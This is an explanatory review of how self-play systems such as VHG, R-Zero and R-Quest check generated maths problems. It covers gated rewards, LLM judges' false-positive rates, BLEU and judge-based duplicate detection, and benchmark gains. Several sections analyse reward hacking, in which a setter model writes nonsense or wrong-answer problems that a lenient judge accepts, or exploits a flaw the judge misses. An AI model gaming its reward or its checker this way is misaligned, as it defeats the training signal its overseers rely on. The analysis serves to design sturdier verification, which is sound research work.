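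Their mathematical analysis explains how this can happen even when a model is good at the main task. In one of their examples, a model can either answer briefly or work carefully. Answering briefly always earns the brevity point and earns the correctness point 10% of the time, for an average reward of 1.1. Working carefully earns the correctness point 91% of the time and the brevity point 10% of the time, for an average reward of 1.01. In this simplified version of GRPO, training settles on brief answers whatever the starting point, because brevity is the more reliable source of reward.

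Lowering the weight on brevity delayed the collapse in the experiments but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. Counting brevity only when the answer was correct worked much better, raising Qwen3-4B's score for solving a problem within four attempts to 0.581, compared with 0.220 for the plain sum.

A setter can reliably earn the reward for solver failure by writing nonsense, because the solver fails on it every time. The comparison with a solver is not exact, because a setter that tries and fails to write a sound problem usually still earns this reward, whereas a solver earns nothing for a careful wrong answer. But the same practical lesson seems to apply, that adding rewards together requires a weight that stays right as the models change, while a gate does not.

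Adding rewards before comparing them also discards information. If validity and difficulty each count for one point, a broken pair that the solver always fails and a sound pair that it always solves both earn 1, and GRPO treats them identically. *GDPO* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing outputs on each reward separately and then adding the results, but success on one reward can still make up for failure on another. Li, Woo and colleagues found that the collapse also occurred with methods that rescaled each reward separately.

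Other researchers have arrived at the same design for different tasks. *ReCode* (2025) trains models to write programs and uses a neural network to score the quality of their reasoning, but the score counts only if the program passes its tests. When the score was added to the other rewards without this condition, models could raise it without writing better programs. The gated version also lets the model keep learning when every program in a group passes, because the reasoning scores still differ. Difficulty has the same effect in VHG, where the rewards for eight accepted pairs usually differ.

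The closest parallel to VHG's soft verifier is *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), in which a generator writes false claims and a detector tries to spot them. The generator earned a reward whenever the detector found nothing wrong, so it could earn the reward by writing true statements. To prevent this, *Hallucination Self-Play* first checked that each output was false. A string comparison looked for the correct answer in the text, and an LLM then looked for paraphrases of it. An output could earn the reward for evading the detector only if neither check found the correct answer.

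### Scores instead of verdicts

LLM judges can also rate a question on a scale. *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) combines both approaches. It generates factual questions from Wikipedia to teach models little-known facts, then filters the questions in two steps with two judges, DeepSeek V3.2 and a large Qwen model.

The preliminary step has three pass-or-fail tests: the answer must not be inferable from the question, must be objectively verifiable, and must be correct. One question that fails the first test asks in which Indian union territory the Jammu and Kashmir State Film Development Corporation promotes cinema. The corporation's name contains the answer.

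The instructions tell judges to fail a question only if it contains the exact text of the answer, which is narrower than the description of the first test suggests. Another question in the same instructions asks which "major global event beginning in 1939" probably ended a company's car production. The answer, the Second World War, is easy to infer, but the question would pass because those words do not appear in it. A literal test would also work badly in mathematics, where short answers often appear in the question by chance. For example, "How many of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 are prime?" contains its answer, 2, but does not give it away.

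The correctness test is also lenient, because a question passes if the judge answers "unknown". The researchers probably chose this rule because they wanted questions about obscure facts, and rejecting every fact the judge couldn't confirm from memory would remove many of them. The same rule would be risky for a setter rewarded for difficulty, because problems too hard for the judge to check would pass automatically.

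Questions that pass the preliminary step receive up to 12 points: four for educational value and two each for being specific, for internal logic, for how well the answer follows from the question, and for the supporting knowledge. A question survives if the two judges' average is at least 8 and it has no zero in any category. Full marks for educational value and specificity can therefore make up for weaknesses elsewhere, since one point in each of the other categories brings the total to 9. One point for logic can mean that the question is slightly ambiguous, and one point for the answer can mean gaps in the reasoning. By contrast, VHG's judge should return "false" for an ambiguous problem, and the pair would earn nothing.

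Li, Lan and colleagues face less of this risk than a setter-solver system would, because they do not train the question writer on the scores. They use the scores only to filter out poor questions after they are written. Without the filter, the average result on six tests of factual knowledge fell from 22.8 to 21.7. If the score were a reward, a setter could learn to write questions that score well on educational value but have barely adequate logic.

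### When a bad pair pays better than a good one

A gate's one serious weakness is that the reward is largest where the judge's mistakes do the most harm. A pair with a wrong reference usually has a pass rate close to zero, so if the judge accepts it, its reward is close to 1, the maximum.

A simple calculation shows when this makes bad pairs profitable. It is an illustration, not a result from Lai and colleagues. Let f be the judge's false-positive rate, v the share of sound pairs that it accepts, and a the solver's pass rate on a sound pair. A bad pair with a pass rate of zero earns 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise, so on average it earns f. A sound pair earns v × (1 − a) on average. The bad pair pays better when

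f > v × (1 − a)

The table applies this to several judges. The first row uses the rates from Shen and colleagues' test of DeepSeek-R1, which judged questions without solutions. The rates in the other rows are invented.

| Judge | f | v | Average reward for a sound pair with a pass rate of 0.6 | A bad pair pays better than sound pairs with a pass rate above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 on questions alone | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
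| Accurate | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Strict | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Lenient | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Blind to one kind of flaw | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

With the rates in the first row, a setter gets more reward from a bad pair than from any sound problem that the solver gets right more than 77% of the time. VHG's seeds are problems that the base model solves at least 75% of the time, so a setter that has so far learned to make only small changes could be in this range. As its sound problems get harder, they earn more reward and the incentive to produce bad pairs shrinks, unless the judge also starts to reject more sound problems because they are hard.

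The last row is the most worrying. A false-positive rate averages over many kinds of error, and a judge that catches most of them may still regularly miss one kind. A setter need not produce a representative mixture of errors. If it happens on a flaw that the judge accepts 70% of the time, its reward depends on that rate rather than the average.

The break-even point is the same for a weak setter. Suppose its attempts to write a sound problem succeed 30% of the time and otherwise produce bad pairs with a pass rate of zero. Those failures receive an average reward of f, the same as deliberate nonsense. Trying is therefore still worthwhile whenever the reward for a sound pair exceeds f, but the advantage is only 30% as large, so chance can more easily obscure it during training.

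GRPO can magnify one wrongly accepted pair even when the judge has accepted most of the group. Suppose a group has five sound pairs that each earn 0.4, two rejected pairs that earn 0, and one bad pair that the judge accepted, which earns 1. The average is 0.375. Each sound pair is 0.025 above it and the bad pair is 0.625 above it, so training reinforces the bad pair 25 times as strongly as each sound one.

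Invalid pairs are also more common among the problems that appear hardest. Lai and colleagues measured this for integrals, where the exact check shows which pairs are valid, and found that the valid share fell almost steadily as the pass rate fell. How much this distorts the accepted pairs depends on how many invalid ones the judge receives. *Heimdall* (2025) trained a model to verify solutions and applied it to 8,192 machine-written problems and solutions from the NuminaMath collection. The model classified nearly half as incorrect.

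Suppose 50 of 100 pairs are bad and all 50 have a pass rate of zero, as do 5 of the 50 sound pairs. A judge that accepts 16% of bad pairs (f = 0.16) and 69% of sound ones (v = 0.69) would accept 8 bad pairs and about 34 sound ones, so 19% of the accepted pairs would be bad. But the accepted pairs with a pass rate of zero earn the full reward, and these would include all 8 bad pairs and only three or four sound ones.

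The pass-rate band that Lai and colleagues use for the solver's data removes problems with a pass rate of zero, including the sound ones. They kept such problems for integrals, where the reference is known to be right. The solver loses little from this filtering, since under GRPO it learns nothing from a problem that every attempt fails. But the band does not change the setter's reward, and it does not catch an ambiguous problem on which half of the solver's answers match the reference.

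Another option is to change the setter's reward. In *D²Evo* (2026), a question earns the full reward when the solver's pass rate is within a chosen middle range, and less the further it falls outside. A question with a wrong reference answer that no attempt matches would then earn little even if a judge accepted it. However, the setter also earns less for sound problems at the limit of the solver's ability, and it has as much incentive to write questions with two readings as it does in R-Zero.

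All of this depends on f, the share of bad outputs that the judge approves, and f is harder to measure than it may seem. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) used an LLM judge to check groups of generated forecasting questions. For one type of group, the judge approved 369 of 404, and a manual review of 50 approved groups found no errors. This gives 95% confidence that at most 5.82% of the approved groups were bad. If 5.82% were bad, that would be about 21 groups. The judge rejected only 35, so even if all of those were bad, it would have approved about 38% of the bad groups. A clean audit of approved outputs is therefore compatible with a high false-positive rate when bad outputs are rare. To measure f directly, researchers have to give the judge pairs that they already know to be bad and count how many it approves.

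## How can copied and repeated problems be detected?

A generated problem can be valid and have the right answer but be of little use because it adds nothing new. Comparisons can show whether the setter copied the seed (by comparing the problem with its seed), keeps writing the same type of problem (by comparing it with others in the batch), or gives away the answer in the question (by comparing the question with its answer).

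### Questions that contain their own answer

When answers are distinctive names, a simple text search finds most questions that reveal their own answers. Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Search Self-play*, train a model to write questions that take several web searches to answer. The model starts from a known answer, such as a person's name, and works backwards to a question. A rule-based filter then discards any question that contains the original answer. *Tempo-Zero* uses a program to check its questions about videos for the same fault.

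Lu and colleagues use a question only if the solver can answer it from the setter's own search results. A question that contains its answer passes this test however poor it is. The setter may therefore learn to give answers away, even though it is rewarded for difficulty and doing so makes questions easier.

Text search is less useful in mathematics, where a question can give away its answer without stating it. In VHG's triangle problem, for example, the added condition gives away the answer, −1/14, although that number appears nowhere in the question.

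### What word overlap measures

The usual way to find copies and repeats is to compare wording. R-Zero uses BLEU, a score originally developed for machine translation. BLEU calculates the share of single words in one text that also occur in another, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It combines the four shares into a score between 0 and 1, which it lowers if the first text is shorter. Identical questions of normal length score 1.

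Huang and colleagues define the distance between two questions as one minus their BLEU score, and group questions whose average distance is below 0.5. Each question then loses reward equal to its group's share of the batch. For example, if ten questions in a batch of 100 form a group, each loses 0.1.

The table applies R-Zero's BLEU settings to four pairs of questions. The last pair comes from *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), and the other three are illustrative examples.

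| Pair of questions | What differs | BLEU score | Does R-Zero group them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How many positive divisors does 6! have?" and "Find the number of positive divisors of 6!" | Wording only | 0.1 | No |
| "How many positive divisors does 6! have?" and "How many positive divisors does 10! have?" | One number | 0.6 | Yes |
| "How many positive divisors of 10! are even?" and "How many positive divisors of 10! are perfect squares?" | The mathematics | 0.7 | Yes |
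| Colouring 10 houses in a row with 3 colours, and 20 houses with 10 colours, so that neighbours differ | Story and numbers | 0.2 | No |

BLEU misses the exact copy in the first row and groups the two different problems in the third. The two house problems use the same method: choose any colour for the first house, then any colour except the previous house's for each later one. This gives 3 × 2⁹ and 10 × 9¹⁹ colourings. But the questions share few runs of words, so their BLEU score is low.

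Changing one word can break up to four of the four-word runs, so a few changes spread through a short question leave almost no runs in common. New notation has the same effect because R-Zero splits text only at spaces, so a formula with renamed variables counts as different words. Changing a number has a smaller effect on its own, as the second row shows, but it adds to the effect of other changes.

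BLEU detects reworded copies more easily when the question is longer. Li, He and colleagues give three phrasings of a question about arranging the letters of "MATHEMATICS" as an example of repetition that BLEU may miss. But with R-Zero's settings, the first two have a BLEU score of about 0.6, which is enough to group them.

Even a crude repetition penalty seems to help. When Huang and colleagues removed it, R-Zero's mathematics average fell from 49.07 to 45.76, a larger drop than when they removed the agreement filter.

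### How much repetition R-Zero's penalty missed

Li, Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 200 questions that R-Zero had selected for solver training in its fifth round, by which time most were invalid. They had GPT-5.6-Sol group the questions by type. Two questions counted as the same type if they shared a distinctive mathematical setup and posed the same kind of task, even if their wording, notation or numbers differed.

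The three largest types made up 59.5% of the sample, and R-Zero's BLEU clustering split the largest type into 22 clusters. In one example, two questions defined the same sequence and required the same computation, but the clustering separated them because their wording and indexing differed.

This splitting weakens the penalty because it grows with cluster size. The largest type must have made up at least a fifth of the sample. If one cluster held a fifth of a batch, each question in it would lose 0.2 from a reward that cannot exceed 1. If the same questions were split evenly among 22 clusters, each would lose about 0.009. The real clusters were presumably uneven, so some questions would lose more, but the penalty was probably far weaker than intended.

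The five largest types made up 17.0% of a sample of 200 questions in the first round and 69.0% by the fifth. GPT-5.6-Sol grouped the questions one at a time, so the result could depend on their order. To account for this, the researchers averaged over three random orders.

R-Zero's penalty also covers only the current batch, so the setter can repeat questions from earlier rounds without penalty. Li, He and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each new R-Zero question with the three most similar earlier ones, and the share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. They counted two questions as duplicates if both used the same core method, such as the quadratic formula, and told GPT-4o to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt. Because this standard is broad, the rise is better evidence of repetition than the percentages themselves.

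### Comparing the mathematics instead of the wording

An alternative is to compare how the problems are solved. In R-Diverse, a coding model translates each question into a short Python function, replacing names such as "apples" with variables and moving the numbers out of the main code. A second model converts the code into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar programs get similar embeddings. The setter loses reward when a question's embedding is too close to others in the batch or to those stored from earlier rounds.

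With Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Diverse reached a mathematics average of 52.59. Going back to comparing problems by their wording lowered this to 50.50, and removing the memory of earlier rounds lowered it to 49.62. The benefit may be smaller, because when Li, Huang and colleagues rebuilt R-Diverse from its published description, its best average was 49.82, only 0.72 points above R-Zero's.

Translating a question into code can also hide its flaws. In the second question about houses, each of the 20 houses gets a "unique" colour from a palette of 10, which is impossible if taken literally. The coding model is instructed to infer what a flawed question probably meant and not to object to the flaw. This helps it recognise repeated types, but the resulting code can't be used to check whether the question is sound.

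R-Quest, built by Li, Huang and colleagues, uses an LLM to compare the questions directly. The judge is a frozen copy of the base model, so its weights do not change during training. It receives two questions and decides whether they are variations of the same exercise. The judge is instructed not to treat problems as different only because their constants or formulas differ, or as the same only because they share a broad topic. If they have no clear and specific common pattern, it should answer "different".

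Each batch starts with 2,048 questions, which would make about 2.1 million pairs. To save computation, R-Quest compares each question with only a few others, normally 8, drawn at random from the batch. If the judge finds even one match, the question gets no reward for difficulty.

Suppose the judge would match a question with a share p of the others in the batch. One random comparison finds no match with probability 1 − p, so the chance of passing all K is approximately

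(1 − p)ᴷ

For a type that makes up 10% of the batch, the chance of passing eight comparisons is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. For a type that makes up 30%, it is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. The table assumes that the judge recognises every repeat and makes no false matches:

| Type's share of the batch | Chance of passing, K = 8 | Chance of passing, K = 16 | Passing questions of this type as a share of the batch, K = 8 |
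|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | 3.4% |
| 30% | 6% | 0.3% | 1.7% |

The last column shows why this check discourages repetition so strongly. With eight comparisons, the number of passing questions of one type is highest when that type makes up a ninth of the batch. If its share grows further, fewer of its questions can earn a reward. R-Zero's penalty is much milder. Even if its clustering were perfect, a question whose type made up 30% of the batch could still earn up to 0.7.

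The judge's mistakes can make the check too weak or too strict. If a type fills 30% of the batch but the judge misses half of the matches, p is only 0.15, and about 27% of those questions pass instead of 6%. If the judge wrongly matches 5% of unrelated pairs, an original question has only a 66% chance of passing. Making more comparisons catches more repeats but also wrongly rejects more original questions.

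### Copying that remained in VHG

An exact check of the answer does not prevent copying. In VHG's integration task, the setter receives a seed function and should turn it into a new problem. If the seed is eˣ − 2√x, the setter can ask for the integral of eˣ − 1/√x and give the seed back as the answer. Differentiation confirms the answer, so the hard verifier accepts the pair.

Lai and colleagues found that 4.6% of the reference answers their program could parse in training were copies of the seed, compared with 6.6% in validation. Different seeds rarely led to the same problem. In training, 0.15% of the functions to be integrated appeared under more than one seed, and none did in validation.

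Repetition from a single seed was far more common. At the end of the first iteration, the setter wrote ten pairs for each validation seed. Of these pairs, 249 were valid, but they contained only 102 distinct functions to integrate. No function appeared under two validation seeds, so the setter evidently repeated problems when writing from the same seed.

Before using generated problems as seeds for later iterations, Lai and colleagues remove duplicates by comparing the exact expressions and, separately, their numerical fingerprints. A fingerprint is typically the values that an expression takes at a few fixed points. For example, sin 2x and 2 sin x cos x look different but are equal at every point, with a value of about 0.909 at x = 1. A fingerprint can therefore detect a copy written in a different form, but not one with a changed coefficient, such as 3eˣ in place of eˣ, because the values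 differ.

VHG picks new seeds from the remaining problems, starting with those whose embeddings are farthest from those of its existing seeds. This favours variety without a fixed limit on similarity. Removing duplicates at this stage improves the data but does not teach the setter to vary its problems.

For general mathematics, Lai and colleagues sampled 100 problems that the LLM judge had accepted, and GPT-5.6 Sol found 99 distinct structures among them. This is good evidence that the setter was not writing the same problem for every seed. It is weak evidence about repetition from a single seed, because if the problems were spread evenly over the 1,711 seeds, a sample of 100 would contain only about three pairs that shared a seed.

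### How strict should the check be?

Whether a problem counts as new depends on the rule. VHG's judge may accept a problem that only changes 6! in the seed to 10!, while under R-Quest's instructions the two would count as the same exercise. The broader definition that GPT-4o applied for R-Diverse might even rule out the question about square divisors of 10!, because that question and the seed both count choices of exponents in a prime factorisation.

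A loose rule lets the setter earn rewards for near-copies, so the solver trains on problems it has already practised. A strict rule removes near-copies but can also remove useful variants. For example, the question about square divisors is similar to the one about counting all the divisors, but it is a good next step for a solver that can already do the latter.

Li, Huang and colleagues tested a stricter check by doubling the number of comparisons, K, from 8 to 16. In the fourth round, the five largest types made up 16.8% of the questions, compared with 30.0% at K = 8. But the solver's mathematics scores were lower than at K = 8 in all five rounds. The researchers suggest that the stricter check suppressed harder variants of familiar exercises. False matches could also explain part of the loss, because the judge had twice as many chances to make them.

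With its validity check but without its novelty check, R-Quest's best mathematics average over five rounds fell from 51.64 to 51.02, its code average from 62.69 to 61.98 and its general-reasoning average from 32.75 to 31.80. The differences are small, and scores on two of the seven mathematics benchmarks were higher without the novelty check.

Over ten rounds, the version without the novelty check declined somewhat but stayed above the untrained model, while the version without the validity check collapsed. Repetition seems to do less harm than invalid questions in this system, so a moderately loose novelty check may be reasonable. R-Quest's novelty check also ignores difficulty, so when a question type is common, it is random whether the hardest or easiest version is kept.

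## How much does judge-backed checking improve the trained model?

Lai and colleagues tested VHG in general mathematics by training Qwen3-4B-Base on generated problems and comparing it with the same model trained in other ways. They ran the setter-solver loop once. They trained the solver on 16,536 of the problems that GPT-5.4 had accepted and used the rest to help choose which saved version of the solver to keep.

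They then measured pass@1, the average share of attempts that reach the right answer, on eight benchmarks ranging from grade-school word problems (GSM8K) to three years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The solver attempted each problem 16 times. The table gives the overall scores and some individual benchmark scores, with the three AIME years averaged. "Plain GRPO" means reinforcement learning without a setter or generated problems.

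| Training | Overall | GSM8K | MATH | Olympiad | AIME 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 56.79 | 73.91 | 66.92 | 34.88 | 7.71 |
| Plain GRPO | 67.62 | 90.17 | 76.76 | 39.60 | 10.97 |
| Plain GRPO plus the setter's fine-tuning data | 67.54 | 89.89 | 76.28 | 39.91 | 10.69 |
| R-Zero, best of three rounds | 66.20 | 91.37 | 73.59 | 35.41 | 8.40 |
| VHG | 69.01 | 90.61 | 78.99 | 42.13 | 12.50 |

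VHG finished 12.22 points above the base model, but plain GRPO alone gained 10.83 points. The generated problems therefore added 1.39 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.86 to 1.93. Since the overall score weights every problem equally, this is about 40 more problems solved out of roughly 2,900. The Olympiad problems contributed the most to this gain. On GSM8K, which makes up nearly half of the problems, VHG gained only 0.44 points over plain GRPO and finished slightly behind R-Zero.

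VHG's measured gain over the base model also depends on how the base model was tested. Lai and colleagues measured the base model at 73.91 on GSM8K, while Huang and colleagues measured the same model at 87.79. If the higher figure is right, the base model's overall score would be about 63, and half of VHG's 12-point gain would disappear. Part of the gain probably came from learning to present answers in the form that the grading program requires. An untrained model often can solve a problem but fails to do this, and almost any reinforcement learning corrects it quickly.

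Scores are comparable only within a single paper. Huang and colleagues reported a MATH score of 79.60 for R-Zero, which is higher than VHG's 78.99, but R-Zero never passed 73.59 when Lai and colleagues ran it. On Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, the two papers' scores for R-Zero differ by more than 24 points.

### Larger gains with an exact verifier

Lai and colleagues also trained a solver on integrals. The table compares VHG's gains in the two settings after one iteration, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

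| VHG's gain in points over | Integration | General mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 19.99 (18.42 to 21.55) | 12.22 (11.41 to 13.03) |
| Plain GRPO | 4.29 (2.82 to 5.78) | 1.39 (0.86 to 1.93) |
| Plain GRPO plus the setter's fine-tuning data | 5.85 (4.62 to 7.09) | 1.47 (0.93 to 2.01) |
| R-Zero, best round | 10.86 (9.19 to 12.53) | 2.81 (1.96 to 3.67) |

The gain over plain GRPO is about three times as large for integrals as for general mathematics. This difference can't be attributed entirely to the exact verifier, because the tasks also differ in other ways. Integration is a narrow skill, so thousands of new integrals are close to what the benchmarks test. The generated problems in general mathematics cover many subjects, and the solver has little room left to improve on GSM8K. Isolating the verifier's contribution would require training on integrals twice, once with the exact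 check and once with an LLM judge.

The second and third iterations on integrals brought smaller gains, raising pass@1 by 2.91 and 0.84 points. The third iteration had no measurable effect on pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts is right, so by then the solver was becoming more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve.

The integration-trained solver also improved on tests unrelated to integrals. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 34.65 to 39.63, and its score on the programming test HumanEval+ rose from 62.35 to 68.16. R-Zero's best round gained less on both. The comparison did not include plain GRPO, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would have come from any reinforcement learning on integrals.

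### Validity first, difficulty later

The exact check also lets us track what the setter learned. In the first 50 training steps, the share of valid pairs rose from 30.6% to 65.2%. The valid problems got slightly easier, if anything, as the solver's pass rate on them rose from 36.2% to 42.0%. From step 50 to step 200, the pass rate fell to 17.6% and the valid share rose to 75.5%. Problems that were both valid and hard (a pass rate of at most 30%) rose from 27.5% to 58.5% of all the setter's problems.

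The gated reward explains this order fairly well. At the start, the average reward was about 0.306 × (1 − 0.362), or 0.20. Making the valid problems so hard that the solver always failed would have raised it to only 0.31, while making every pair valid at the same difficulty would have raised it to 0.64. Improving validity therefore offered the larger gain at first, and increasing difficulty offered more once most pairs passed.

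Harder integrals aren't necessarily more interesting. Lai and colleagues print two that no sampled attempt by the base model solved. The setter built both by multiplying the seed by a simple function (log x in one case, the cube root of x + 1 in the other) and differentiating the product. The result is a long expression that is hard to integrate unless you recognise the product rule. Over the three iterations, the average valid expression grew from about 24 components to 44. Training on such problems evidently helped, but the solver may have learned to undo a few constructions the setter often used, as well as to integrate better in general.

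Nobody can draw the same learning curve for general mathematics, because if an LLM judge accepts more pairs as training goes on, the setter may be writing sounder problems or getting better at satisfying that judge.

### How much could be chance?

The confidence intervals in the table come from a bootstrap. Lai and colleagues repeatedly resampled the benchmark problems with replacement and recalculated the gain each time, to account for chance in which problems a benchmark contains. For the first-iteration comparisons, they also resampled the solver's attempts, to account for chance in its answers. Each result comes from a single training run, so the intervals exclude variation between runs, as Lai and colleagues state.

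In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), three GRPO runs that differed only in random seed had a standard deviation of 0.46 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.44 for a 7-billion-parameter one, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. The corresponding figures in *QLPO* (2026) were 0.7 for a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.5 for a 7-billion-parameter one.

If scores for VHG and plain GRPO each had a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs, the difference between one run of each would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points from training alone. Adding the uncertainty measured by the bootstrap would widen the interval around the 1.39-point gain to roughly −0.1 to 2.9. The gain would still be more likely real than not, but no longer clearly distinguishable from zero. The 2.81-point lead over R-Zero and the 4.29-point gain on integrals would still be distinguishable from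 zero after the same adjustment.

This estimate is rough, since three runs are a small sample and the models and benchmarks were different. Lai and colleagues' overall score may also be steadier, because it gives small benchmarks less weight. But VHG trains a setter and then a solver on what the setter wrote, so chance can affect its results more than if it trained a solver alone. *What Broke & Why* gives a similar practical rule, listing a 2-point accuracy gain from reinforcement learning among the claims that a single run cannot support.

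The scores on individual benchmarks are reason for even more caution. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models twenty times each and found that pass@1 had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points between runs, and that small tests such as AIME 2024 were the least stable. Each AIME year has 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises a single run's score by more than 3 points. Averaging 16 attempts, as Lai and colleagues did, reduces this noise by about three quarters. Even so, VHG beat plain GRPO by 4.8 points on AIME 2026 and lost to it by 0.8 on AIME 2024, and there is no obvious reason why the generated problems would help with one year's exam and not the other's.

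Lai and colleagues pooled the three years to compare VHG with R-Zero and found that VHG led by 4.10 points, with an interval of 1.53 to 6.94. VHG led plain GRPO by only 1.5 points on the same 90 problems, a difference of between one and two problems.

### The rules, the judge or a stronger model's knowledge?

VHG's lead over R-Zero is weak evidence that judging itself improves the trained model. VHG used models much stronger than the one being trained to write its first examples, judge the setter's pairs and select the solver's problems. R-Zero had neither this help nor any seed problems. Plain GRPO, which has no setter or judge, also beat R-Zero's best round. Its margin of 1.42 points was half of VHG's.

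GPT-5.4's filtering also passes knowledge to the solver. If it rejects pairs whose reference answers it judges wrong, the solver trains mostly on answers that a far stronger model has approved, whereas R-Zero's solver trains on its own majority vote. R-Zero might have done nearly as well as VHG if GPT-5.4 had filtered its questions and labels too, in which case the elaborate reward for the setter would matter less than it appears to.

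In one ablation (an experiment that adds or removes a single component), Lai and colleagues added the setter's fine-tuning data to plain GRPO. The overall score was almost unchanged, at 67.54 compared with 67.62 without it, and the score on integrals was about 1.6 points lower. Giving the solver some problems written by a strong model is evidently not enough. But the data included fewer than 1,900 examples for general mathematics, far fewer than the generated problems that VHG's solver trained on, so the ablation doesn't rule out that a larger set from the same strong model would have worked as well.

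Lai and colleagues did not train a setter with the rule filter alone, which would have shown what the judge adds. They also did not try a judge no stronger than the setter, or apply GPT-5.4's selection to the output of an untrained setter. Without these experiments, we can't tell how much of the 1.39 points came from the rules, the judge or the strong models' knowledge.

*Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the judge's effect. Its setter, solver and judge all start from the same model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, so the judge brings in no outside knowledge. The judge scores each question for clarity and solvability, and only questions scoring at least 0.7 out of 1 enter the training pool. The best version of the system averaged 59.87 across 22 benchmarks in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, compared with 55.33 for the untrained model. Without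 the judge's filter, the average was 56.15, a loss of 3.72 of the 4.54 points gained.

This suggests that a judge can help even when it is no stronger than the model it trains. Without the filter, however, the solver scored higher on GSM8K (85.60 instead of 82.20) and MATH (67.40 instead of 65.80), though much lower on Olympiad problems (19.40 instead of 32.46). Nearly all of the overall loss came from the eight benchmarks unrelated to the system's starting questions. If unsound questions damage mathematical reasoning, it is odd that two of the main mathematics tests improved. The filter may have prevented some other kind of drift, such as a change in how the model writes its answers, or the run without it may have scored low by chance.

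In the same experiments, removing the reward for correct formatting lowered the score by only 0.43 points, which Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute to the judge's tendency to give badly formatted questions low scores anyway. Simple format rules may therefore add little to the final score in a system with a working judge. They would still avoid some calls to the judge, and VHG's rules cover more than format. The ablation also kept the judge's score as one part of the weighted sum that made up the setter's reward, so it tested filtering the solver's data, not gating the setter's reward.

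The information a judge is given about a task can matter as much as having a judge at all. *AgentEvolver* (2025) trained software agents on generated tasks and used an LLM judge to score their attempts. When the judge had neither written scoring principles nor reference solutions, the agents barely improved, although the tasks were good. Adding the principles helped significantly, and adding a reference solution for each task brought the agents close to what they achieved with human-made data. This judge scored solutions in a different field, but the results are a reason to doubt that VHG's results would carry over to a judge with vaguer instructions than VHG's five verdicts.

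Lai and colleagues describe their comparison with R-Zero as one between complete systems, for which fully matched configurations are "not applicable". A closer match is possible, at least for similar systems. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) compared its method with a version of R-Zero rebuilt with the same base model, hardware, training budget and solver procedure, so only the setter's reward and starting point differed. VHG's comparison with plain GRPO is also not fully matched, because plain GRPO has no setter to train. Training the setter took 104 of the 248 GPU-hours that VHG used on general mathematics, not counting the judges' computation. It is unknown how much the baseline would have gained from using that computing time on more or better existing problems.

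The repair experiment by Li, Huang and colleagues remains better evidence that validity itself matters, because it held the number of questions fixed. A judge in a reward loop can bring the same benefit only as far as it can tell valid questions from invalid ones.

### Who checked the accepted problems?

For general mathematics, the evidence that the accepted problems are valid comes from the two LLM judges, and Lai and colleagues give no false-positive rate for either. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed 100 accepted problems, but only for variety, and no human annotators validated its labels.

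Lai and colleagues claim exact validity only for integrals. They warn that the LLM judge can accept subtle errors, underspecified problems and products of reward hacking, and they present the general-mathematics results as a demonstration of a practical method.

They also estimate that VHG writes more hard problems that pass the check than R-Zero does, both for integrals and in general mathematics. The result is solid for integrals, but the comparison in general mathematics is biased towards VHG because an LLM judge decides which problems pass. VHG's setter was trained throughout to satisfy such a judge, while R-Zero's was trained without one.

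One of the printed examples shows why a human check would be useful. Four planes take off one at a time from an airport with two runways, and the problem asks how many ways the take-offs can be scheduled if each runway is used at least once. There are 4! orders and 2⁴ − 2 ways to assign the runways, which gives 24 × 14 = 336. Someone who counts only the order on each runway would get 72, although "one at a time" favours counting the overall order.

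None of the base model's sampled attempts solved this problem. Small models do make counting mistakes, so the problem may be sound but surprisingly hard for Qwen3-4B-Base. But its reference answer, which Lai and colleagues don't print, may also be wrong.

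## What other ways are there to check generated problems?

VHG uses an LLM judge to decide whether a problem is sound and whether its answer is right. Other systems base one or both decisions on a proof checker, a document, the solver's own answers, or a judge trained alongside the other models. Several check one property well but barely check the other.

### A proof checker with a judge of usefulness

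*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, by Bailey, Wen and colleagues, describes SGS, a system that tries to prove as many as possible of 3,323 target theorems in the formal language Lean. For each target still unproved, the setter writes a simpler, related theorem for practice. The solver tries to prove it eight times, and Lean checks each attempt. The setter doesn't supply a reference solution, which could be wrong, and a false theorem can't earn a reward because it can't be proved.

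The setter's reward is a product:

reward = difficulty × Guide score

Difficulty is one minus the pass rate, but it drops to zero if every attempt fails or if the pass rate is among the highest 30% in the batch. The Guide is an LLM judge that gives three ratings: relevance to the target (0 to 5), redundant premises (0 or 1) and complexity of the conclusion (0 to 4). It combines them as follows:

Guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

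A theorem with a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundant premises scores 6 out of 8. If the complexity is 3 or 4, the score is zero, however relevant the theorem is.

Lean already checks whether a theorem is true, so the Guide only has to judge whether it is useful. When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, over 80% of the generated theorems ended up with conclusions that joined several claims with "or", compared with less than 10% of the targets. The average conclusion also grew to nearly ten times the normal length.

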